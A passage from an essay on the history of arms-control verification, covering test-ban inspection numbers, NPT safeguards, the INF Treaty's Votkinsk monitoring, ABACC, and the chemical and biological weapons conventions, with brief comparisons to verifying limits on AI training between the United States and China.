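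But in 1988 the United States announced that it could not conclude a START agreement while the radar stood. It had time to apply this pressure because the radar was enormous and still unfinished when the Americans found it, as Brown's double bind would predict. The United States might have had much less time to respond to a violation that fit inside an ordinary building.

### The case against tolerance

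Conservative critics thought the double bind was wishful thinking. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the prospect of detection had not deterred Soviet violations and that many of the violations were militarily significant. Its leading examples were a new long-range missile (the SS-25) and the installation of missile-tracking radars. Hafemeister also counts the SS-25 as a violation. The disagreement was over how much such violations mattered, which a standard based on "military significance" cannot settle by itself.

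Part of the dispute was about what nuclear weapons are for. Gerard Smith, who led the American team in SALT I, thought their main purpose was to deter the other side from using its own. On that view, a country that can retaliate has little to fear from a rival with a few more warheads. His opponents replied that a country could use superior numbers to coerce as well as to fight. If they were right, a country might have good reason to cheat even for a small lead.

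Critics also asked what would happen after detection. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, argued in 1961 that a potential violator is deterred by fear that the victim's reaction will outweigh the gains from cheating, not by the risk of discovery, and that democratic governments may find it politically difficult to react. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes this passage and claims that events had proved Iklé right because the Soviets had kept the gains from their violations without significant losses. For example, if inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation but the victim has only a 10% chance of responding seriously to a detected one, the violator runs a 9% risk of punishment, and perfect inspection would raise that risk only to 10%.

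Some opponents of the treaties said that better monitoring would not win them over, because they expected Washington to lack either the will or the weapons to respond to violations.

Another objection is that small breaches are tests, and a government that overlooks them loses credibility when it later objects to a large one. Small breaches may also show what the other side intends, which an earlier Heritage Foundation paper considered more important than their legal status. SIPRI calls the view that small breaches should not be overlooked the "legalistic" school, and points out that monitors who pursue every minor breach have to watch more closely and raise more false alarms.

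SIPRI is harsher on a group it calls "metaphysical", who wanted proof that the Soviets were not cheating at all. Their motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, so no inspection could satisfy someone who treated it as evidence of cheating. When one senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. SIPRI adds that if governments cannot agree on what counts as adequate verification, the alternative is no arms control.

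The critics' best evidence was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted that the treaty was difficult to verify, but defended it on the grounds that biological weapons would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union was then running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The agency may have been right about the nuclear balance, but a tolerant standard did nothing to stop a very large violation, because nobody could reliably detect it.

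### Three inspections or seven

Historians often blame a gap of four inspections a year for the superpowers' failure to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. They first demanded to inspect the site of every unidentified tremor, then asked for 20 inspections a year, and by early 1963 were asking for seven, with a secret fallback of six. The Soviets had raised their offer from none to three. According to SIPRI, Washington maintained throughout that the number was a technical question, while Moscow maintained that it was a political one.

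Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, agrees with Moscow that neither number came from a seismologist. Seismology can supply the probability that a given number of inspections will catch a secret test, but it cannot determine how high that probability should be. Suppose, for example, that ten tremors look suspicious in a typical year, one of them is a secret test, and an inspection always reveals the truth. Three inspections then catch the test 30% of the time, and seven catch it 70% of the time. SIPRI mentions two standards that a government might reasonably adopt. If it wants to be sure for itself, it may ask for a detection probability of about 90%, which would take nine inspections in this example. If it only wants to deter the other side, 30% may be enough, which would take three.

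Some American experts thought three inspections would deter cheating. The Soviets also proposed placing unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each side's territory. These might have reduced the need for inspections, but the United States rejected them. Each extra inspection also gave foreign inspectors another opportunity to spy on the host. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

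The political scientist Nancy Gallagher developed a general thesis about disputes like this one. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the range of sensible answers, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Within that range, political actors decide how much risk to accept, and some of them exploit genuine uncertainty to advance their position. This happened in the debate over whether a country could hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A cavity does muffle the explosion, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a cheat who was caught. Daley expects a similar contest over limits on AI training.

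Gallagher's thesis explains why the Americans kept changing their number, but the science still mattered a great deal. The 1963 treaty covered every kind of test except underground ones, the kind that seismographs could not reliably identify.

A later dispute shows both forces at work. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the size of underground tests, which the United States estimated from seismic signals. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the cap, according to Hafemeister, who was then the State Department's technical lead on testing. The answer depended on how much the geology of the Soviet test site made explosions there look larger than similar ones in Nevada. Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believes the process was politicised to relieve pressure on Washington to accept a complete test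 ban. In 1988 American instruments measured an explosion directly at the Soviet site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

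## Unequal obligations and what the nuclear-weapon states accepted

In 1963, Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a few inspections of each other. Five years later, they were jointly promoting the NPT, which required much more thorough inspections of countries without the bomb. The sceptic's second premise, that stronger states imposed these inspections on weaker ones, is partly true, but most governments had their own reasons to sign.

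### Why most states signed

Non-nuclear states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly because they feared other countries' bombs. A government that joined gave up an option it probably had no plans to use, and gained some assurance that its neighbours had given it up too. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, argues that most of these states thought the treaty was unjust but considered the further spread of nuclear weapons a much greater threat. The inspections were part of the attraction for them, because they could rely more on a neighbour's promise if somebody checked it.

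Many of these states also had a superpower to protect them. The Carnegie Endowment points out that they could do without their own bombs if they were certain their patron would defend them. The patrons used this protection as leverage, especially after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, allies that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up their nuclear ambitions.

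The treaty was unpopular even among protected countries. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador in 1967 that it was hard to get countries to accept "third-class nuclear status". Franz Josef Strauss, a leading West German conservative, compared the treaty to the Treaty of Versailles. His government was asking the superpowers to promise disarmament while seeking a greater say in NATO's nuclear defence.

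Article IV's promise of access to civil nuclear technology probably mattered less than its prominence in the treaty suggests. Dane Swango found that the United States was already providing such help and did not reserve it for treaty members, according to the political scientist Jane Vaynman's discussion of the research in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015). The promise also appealed most to countries without a nuclear industry, which were the least able to build a bomb.

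The promise of disarmament in Article VI came late in the negotiations. The identical drafts that the superpowers introduced in August 1967 had no such article. India and Sweden wanted to tie the renunciation of nuclear weapons to specific steps by the weapon states, including a test ban, smaller arsenals and an end to the production of bomb material. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union replied that insisting on these steps would make a treaty impossible. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, accepted this argument, and in September he introduced the wording that became Article VI, which he called an "imperfect obligation". Sweden eventually accepted it too. India, which was already moving towards a bomb, rejected the treaty.

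The non-nuclear states had two ways to apply pressure. The treaty would initially last only 25 years, and they could call the weapon states to account at a review conference every five years. British officials prepared to tell the West Germans that these reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Alva Myrdal, Sweden's negotiator, asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress on disarmament unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to make lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but failed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it expire.

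Non-nuclear states therefore accepted binding inspections in return for a promise of disarmament with no deadline. This was still a reasonable trade for a country worried mainly about its neighbours, because inspectors would check those neighbours whether or not the superpowers ever disarmed. To that extent, the sceptic's word "imposed" is misleading.

### The superpowers' collusion

A few countries wanted a bomb whatever their neighbours did. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), used game theory to explain how the regime could survive despite them. Their model combines two earlier accounts of the NPT, one as a bargain that states joined freely and the other as a cartel of the states with the bomb, because neither arrangement works alone. The superpowers must coerce the holdouts, but coercion takes so many resources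 that they can do it only if most states comply voluntarily.

Suppose 40 countries could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce at most five of them. If 36 are willing to abstain as long as everyone else does, the superpowers can stop the other four. If only 30 are willing, at least five countries get the bomb, and some of the 30 may then want one too.

The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington punishes a country for its nuclear programme while Moscow shelters it, Moscow may gain an ally to Washington's disadvantage. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private and it disadvantaged certain other states.

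Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. Then France defied Washington within NATO and China fell out with Moscow, and both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were more trouble than they were worth. Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from records of the NPT negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

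The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), agrees that the superpowers colluded but disputes the cause. In his view, the decisive change was that the Soviet Union became able to devastate the United States. With both sides vulnerable, they had to stabilise Europe, and for Moscow that meant above all keeping the bomb away from West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China.

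The Indian case shows that the superpowers enforced the rules selectively, which Nuti's account explains better than a general fear of new nuclear states does. His evidence about Soviet motives is strong, but it does not contradict the model's central point that neither superpower could police the regime if the other undermined it. In *The Birth of an International Community*, Hunt (2015) adds that Latin American leadership, along with the superpowers, helped produce the treaty.

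The reason the superpowers colluded affects whether other rivals would do the same. If they colluded because their allies were unruly, rivals without unruly allies may see little reason to follow. If they colluded because they were vulnerable to each other, new rivals would first have to feel that vulnerability. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the theory in the same forum, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) argues that competition between the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the cooperation the regime relied on.

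### Voluntary safeguards in the United States and China

The NPT nearly failed in 1967 because America's industrial allies objected to its unequal inspections on commercial grounds. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspectors would disrupt their reactors and learn their trade secrets, while American firms faced neither problem. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts this history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of these offers.

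Taking up the American and British offers in full would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states put together. Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only commercially sensitive plants and those of advanced design, since the aim was to reassure competitors.

The American agreement took effect in 1980 and China's in 1989. The IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988 entre la República Popular* (1989) gives the Chinese terms in Spanish. The table compares them with the American text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

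| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities open to selection | All except those Washington excludes on national security grounds | Whichever civil facilities China puts on a list |
| Who picks the ones to inspect | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Taking a facility off the list | At any time, and without advance notice in exceptional circumstances | Whenever China thinks it appropriate, under agreed procedures |
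| Withdrawing nuclear material | Allowed after notifying the IAEA | Allowed after notifying the IAEA |
| Ending the agreement | Six months' notice, if the parties cannot agree on changes | Six months' notice, if a party decides after consultation that the agreement no longer serves its purpose |
| When the IAEA's Board can demand a remedy | When it finds non-compliance | When the IAEA cannot verify that no improper withdrawal took place |

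The last row is surprising because China's agreement keeps the lower burden of proof that applies to non-nuclear states, whereas the U.S. agreement requires the Board to find an actual violation. In practice this makes little difference, because either country can lawfully take its material back.

Both agreements also set the IAEA its usual strict goal, the timely detection of a missing significant quantity. But the obligation being verified is very weak, because inspectors look only for material removed without the required notice. The United States would break its agreement if it secretly removed 8 kg of plutonium from a selected store, but if it notified the IAEA first, nothing in the agreement would stop it from putting the same plutonium in a warhead.

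The IAEA has therefore inspected very little. The United States submitted a list of more than 200 facilities in 1980, and the agency began with two power reactors and a fuel factory. It then rotated inspections among similar plants about every two years until 1988. According to *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page last updated in December 2020, inspectors had visited 12 NRC-licensed facilities since 1980. The IAEA had selected none of these for inspection since 2010, and four only had to submit reports.

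Those figures leave out the Energy Department's sites, some of which the IAEA also inspected. From 1983 to 1985 the agency had unannounced access to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. After President Clinton offered in 1993 to place material the military no longer needed under inspection, the agency began safeguarding highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. So the United States has let foreign inspectors into sensitive plants and shown them material from its weapons programme, but it chose the sites and kept the right to end the arrangement.

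France and Britain gave up more control over their civil plants. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, has inspected all of France's civil nuclear material, and did the same in Britain until Britain left Euratom. Both countries' military programmes remained off limits.

The IAEA's annual findings reflect these limits. For 2024, it concluded that material at selected facilities in the five weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For the United States and China, the IAEA does not try to reach the broader conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

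### China's route into the treaty

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the NPT's cut-off date, so the treaty would have recognised it as a weapon state from the start. Beijing still refused to join, denouncing the NPT as a discriminatory scheme to preserve the two superpowers' nuclear monopoly. In 1975 Vice-Premier Ji Dengkui told a Romanian counterpart that he saw little reason to expect the superpowers to disarm. Citing Henry Kissinger, he said Washington regarded treaties as pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time, according to Eliza Gheorghe's contribution to the forum by Gavin and colleagues.

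China's position softened in the 1980s. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and offered the following year to put some civil plants under safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the offer surprised other delegates, since China was the only one of the five weapon states that had not yet placed any plants under safeguards. In the 1988 safeguards agreement, China declared that it neither favoured nor encouraged proliferation and did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. It did not join the NPT until March 1992, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of treaties.

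The treaty was still as discriminatory when China joined in 1992 as it had been in 1968, but the discrimination favoured China. The treaty recognised its arsenal and left its weapons sites closed to inspectors. In 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, but the protocol mostly concerns its nuclear dealings with states that don't have nuclear weapons.

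China's record is therefore weak evidence about how it would react to a treaty that treated it as an equal, though it suggests that Beijing can accept discrimination against other states. China has never had to accept the position of a non-nuclear state. It was long hostile to a treaty that would have given it a privileged position, so it is hard to imagine it accepting an inferior position from Washington.

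### The Baruch Plan

The first serious proposal to control nuclear weapons would eventually have put every country under the same strict rules. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb and had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material.

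Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed international ownership in an earlier American report. They doubted that inspectors could reliably police plants that governments ran themselves, because the same plant could serve peaceful and military purposes. If only the international authority could run enrichment plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what it was for.

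The plan foundered partly on the order of events. Baruch wanted the control system working, with punishments that no veto could block, before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months of its taking effect and controls to follow. Each proposal asked the other side to take the larger risk:

| | What the United States risks | What the Soviet Union risks |
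|---|---|---|
| Controls first | Little, since it keeps its bombs in the meantime | It halts its own programme and shows foreigners where its industry is, and the Americans may then keep their bombs |
| Disarmament first | It destroys its bombs, and the Soviets may then refuse controls | Little, since it has no bombs to destroy |

In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect together. But a ban can begin on the day a treaty enters into force, while an inspectorate takes years to recruit and train. Breaking the exchange into small steps would have reduced the risk at each step, but the United States would have kept some advantage because it would still have known how to make a bomb after dismantling its last one.

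A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, which led to a first test in 1949. He also objected to the inspections and to losing his veto. The failure is still a warning about applying equal rules to countries that start from unequal positions, because both governments could have accepted the final arrangement in principle and still been unwilling to go first.

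### Should a production ban have the same detection goals for everyone?

A fissile material cutoff would avoid part of this problem by leaving existing bombs alone. It would ban further production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. India and Sweden asked for one in their package in the 1960s, and in 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a "non-discriminatory" and "effectively verifiable" treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the main UN forum for such talks, adopted the same terms in its negotiating mandate in 1995.

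Those two requirements are in tension. In non-nuclear states, inspectors look for a single bomb's worth of material. Would they have to do the same in countries that already have tonnes of it?

One argument is that nuclear-weapon states would not cheat on a production cutoff, because an extra 8 kg of plutonium would make no military difference to them. The US Department of Energy counted about 95 tonnes of plutonium in its stocks in 2009, enough for nearly 12,000 "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. A government with that much has little reason to run a secret plant to make one more bomb, since it could use its existing stocks and a simple cutoff would not forbid this.

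Inspecting the nuclear-weapon states would also be expensive. Full inspection of American and British civil plants would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget in the 1970s, and a fissile material cutoff treaty would add the other nuclear-armed states and many military sites. Some of the plants are old, and their designers did not plan for inspectors to measure the material passing through them. Decades of weapons work have also left traces of plutonium and enriched uranium around these sites, so a suspicious particle is weaker evidence of a violation there than in a country that should have none.

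The opposite view is that every state should face the same inspection goals. Non-nuclear states have put up with unequal inspections since 1970, and many would resent a supposedly non-discriminatory treaty that gave the weapon states an easier test. There is also a security reason, since 8 kg of plutonium that a plant loses track of may be trivial to the government that owns it but extremely valuable to a thief. And if the cutoff is a step towards disarmament, even small amounts of material that inspectors miss while arsenals are large will matter once arsenals are small, as Wiesner's argument about shrinking arsenals implies.

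Looser goals are easier to justify if the cutoff is only meant to stop large arsenals from growing than if it is meant to prevent theft or serve as a basis for disarmament. Many specialists favour a compromise in which inspectors concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and follow the newly produced material from there. Inspectors could then apply the usual goals at the places that matter most without visiting every reactor. They would still need a way to look for secret plants.

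The George W. Bush administration rejected international verification. In 2004 it said that inspections thorough enough to be useful would cost too much, could expose national security secrets, and would still not give high confidence. Its 2006 draft treaty left each country to monitor the others by its own means. The Obama administration resumed support for verification in 2009, but Pakistan then blocked the talks, arguing that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's larger stock. Negotiations had not begun when Harries wrote in 2015.

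A tolerant standard also raises a problem between the weapon states, because it is unclear what they should measure it against. Suppose inspectors only have to catch secret production above 1% of a country's plutonium stock in a year, roughly the rate in the proposal SIPRI described. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has estimated China's military stock at about 3 tonnes.

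| Existing plutonium stock | How much 8 kg would add | Size of a 1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 tonnes (United States) | 0.008% | 950 kg, or about 119 significant quantities |
| 3 tonnes (China) | 0.3% | 30 kg, or about 4 significant quantities |
| 800 kg (a small nuclear power) | 1% | 8 kg, or 1 significant quantity |

The percentage is the same for everyone, but the United States could hide about 30 times as much production as China before it counted. For a country with less than 800 kg, the "tolerant" rule would be stricter than the IAEA's ordinary goal. China would have good grounds to call the rule discriminatory. Yet an equal allowance of 950 kg a year would let the United States secretly add 1% to its stock and China nearly a third.

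## Strict verification between rivals on equal terms

A complete ban avoids the argument over percentages, because every country's limit is zero. Rivals have accepted several such bans, some with demanding inspections and one with none. These bans are the best test of the sceptic's second premise, that stronger states have imposed strict detection only on weaker ones.

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never to build or flight-test new ones. Each side's inspectors could visit the other's missile bases, storage depots, and repair and test sites. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe the treaty as the first between the two countries with intrusive monitoring.

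The hardest site to check was a factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory for as long as 13 years and watch its gates around the clock. They could not go inside, but they could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and use imaging equipment to measure the missile in its canister. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside.

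The canister openings would have been a weak check on their own. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and one was a disguised SS-20, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have only a 10% chance of finding it. With ten disguised missiles, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. The imaging made up for this weakness because inspectors could use it on every large railcar.

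Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The Soviets had less need for the arrangement because the United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one, but American negotiators offered the plant for the sake of reciprocity.

Both sides eliminated their missiles as planned. The United States destroyed its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991 and the Soviet Union its last SS-20 six days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspections continued until May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, each side had only satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

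In 2013 American diplomats told Russia that they suspected a violation, and in 2014 Washington made the accusation public. The accusation concerned a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. The United States believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 km, then tested it over shorter distances from the mobile launcher it deployed with. If so, the missile was illegal. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests were of a different missile.

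Washington showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public. Russia made its own accusations, including that American land-based missile-defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes did not formally meet on this one until late 2016. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

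Continuing the inspections might not have saved the treaty. Podvig and Woolf point out that the negotiators designed them to confirm the elimination of 1980s missiles, and that they were poorly suited to checking the range of a new one. American intelligence detected the new missile without them. The treaty collapsed because the two governments never agreed on the facts and neither was willing to do much to save it. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals can accept strict inspection, since the inspections had worked for the missiles they covered.

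An AI agreement would face a problem like the one at Votkinsk, where the same factory made allowed and banned missiles, because the same chips can carry out allowed and banned training runs. But a model's weights would be harder to track, since they can leave a data centre on a hard drive, while a missile has to leave its factory by rail. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would also have to revise their methods more often than they did for missiles.

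### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil came closer to the IAEA's strict standard than the superpowers did. In the 1970s and early 1980s both had military governments that were speeding up their nuclear programmes, and neither had renounced the bomb. They were also quarrelling over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces how they moved from this rivalry to inspecting each other.

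Brazil and Argentina settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both countries had returned to civilian rule, their presidents declared in 1985 that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. In July 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives of any kind and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December they signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International calls the technical equivalent of full IAEA safeguards. They did not join the NPT until later in the decade.

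The inspectors are engineers and technicians with ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. They often know a plant's technology better than an IAEA inspector would. According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, they also have a motive to look hard, because they don't want their neighbour to get the bomb. In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections and 70 further visits to check the design of facilities, which took 889 inspector-days. Each government pays half of ABACC's annual budget of about $5 million.

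This is a counterexample to the sceptic's premise. Two rivals of similar standing accepted the same obligation and let each other look for the same small quantities of material. Foreign governments had put some pressure on them because many experts, particularly in the United States, feared that one or both would build a bomb. But neither country imposed the inspections on the other, and both accepted them before joining the NPT.

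The counterexample is incomplete because the strict standard also covers undeclared sites. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the two governments did not intend to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to those sites. Neither country has built a bomb since 1991, but neither appears to have wanted one, so the system has never been tested against a government determined to cheat.

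Dunlap calls Argentina and Brazil "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Two directors of ABACC, the countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, told him that creating it required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to submit to strict inspection. Confidence grew first among the engineers and then spread to the politicians. Dunlap doubts the model would work where only one rival has nuclear weapons, as with the two Koreas, but wonders whether it could work between India and Pakistan, which both have them.

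The United States and China both have frontier AI, so they would at least avoid that imbalance. Copying ABACC's staffing would be harder, because an American engineer who inspected a Chinese AI company would probably work for one of its competitors. Hiring independent experts instead would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

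### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States and China have already accepted one ban that applies equally to both and is subject to international inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members follow these rules.

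Inspectors cannot account for every dangerous chemical the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because many of these chemicals have legitimate uses and industry handles them in enormous amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Outside the destruction of declared weapons, inspectors rely mostly on risk assessment and spot checks.

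Chemical inspectors already have to ask what somebody wants a substance for. Waterworks use chlorine to make water safe to drink, for example, and the Syrian government used it as a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemistry because sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspectors do have the advantage that a laboratory can identify sarin in a sample, whereas nobody has a comparable test for a dangerous AI model.

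Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, though it can shield unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. On paper, this rule is strict and applies equally to every member, so a small country could request an inspection of a suspected weapons plant in the United States or China, and neither could veto it.

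OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The United States accused Iran of violations in the early years, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither requested an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

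Andersson Sundén and colleagues think challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a great-power patron. Russia could not have protected Syria with a single vote, so the voting rules cannot fully explain this. Accusers may have worried that they would reveal their intelligence sources, that a search would find nothing and make the suspect look innocent, or that they would face a request for an inspection on their own territory. The OPCW cannot overcome this reluctance because its staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, as its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

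Decades of disuse have left gaps in the arrangements too. By May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies a team could use. Any of these small omissions could delay a team while the host cleaned up a site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked very well for weapons that governments declared, but much less well for those Syria concealed. By 2023 its members had destroyed every declared stockpile, including those of the United States and Russia. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, and inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how Bashar al-Assad's government nevertheless went on using chemical weapons.

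Inspectors suspected fairly early that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. Over 11 years they found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in it, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). They could not settle what was missing until Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited them to undeclared sites. By September 2026 Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

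Russia is a harder case of the same problem because it is itself a great power. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemical munitions, according to a statement published by the OPCW (2026). Even so, when Ukraine sought an investigation in 2025, it proposed a special team like the one that examined attacks in Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that such a team may need majority support from members, whereas a challenge inspection needs only one country's request.

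### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban on equal terms can fail without inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and forbids all its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme, which nearly came to light in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to visit the plant. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

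In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20 missiles in front of American inspectors while secretly making biological weapons. This suggests that inspection mattered more than good faith, but doesn't prove it, because missiles are also much easier to inspect. A plant that grows anthrax can look a lot like one that makes vaccines, so inspectors might have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme even if a treaty had let them in. Governments may simply agree to inspections where inspections are likely to work.

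Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification system in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies and governments could make the same complaint. AI development looks more like biology than missile production because legitimate and forbidden work use much the same equipment.

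### Does political symmetry explain strong verification?

A few treaties make a small sample, and choosing them by hand makes it easy to find whatever pattern one is looking for. Researchers at a two-day event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026 tried to be more systematic. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 arms control agreements a verification score from 0 to 100, based on six variables:

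- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has (weight 2.0)
- how much access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many stages of a weapon's life they cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- whether the agreement provides for satellites and other national intelligence (a lower weight)

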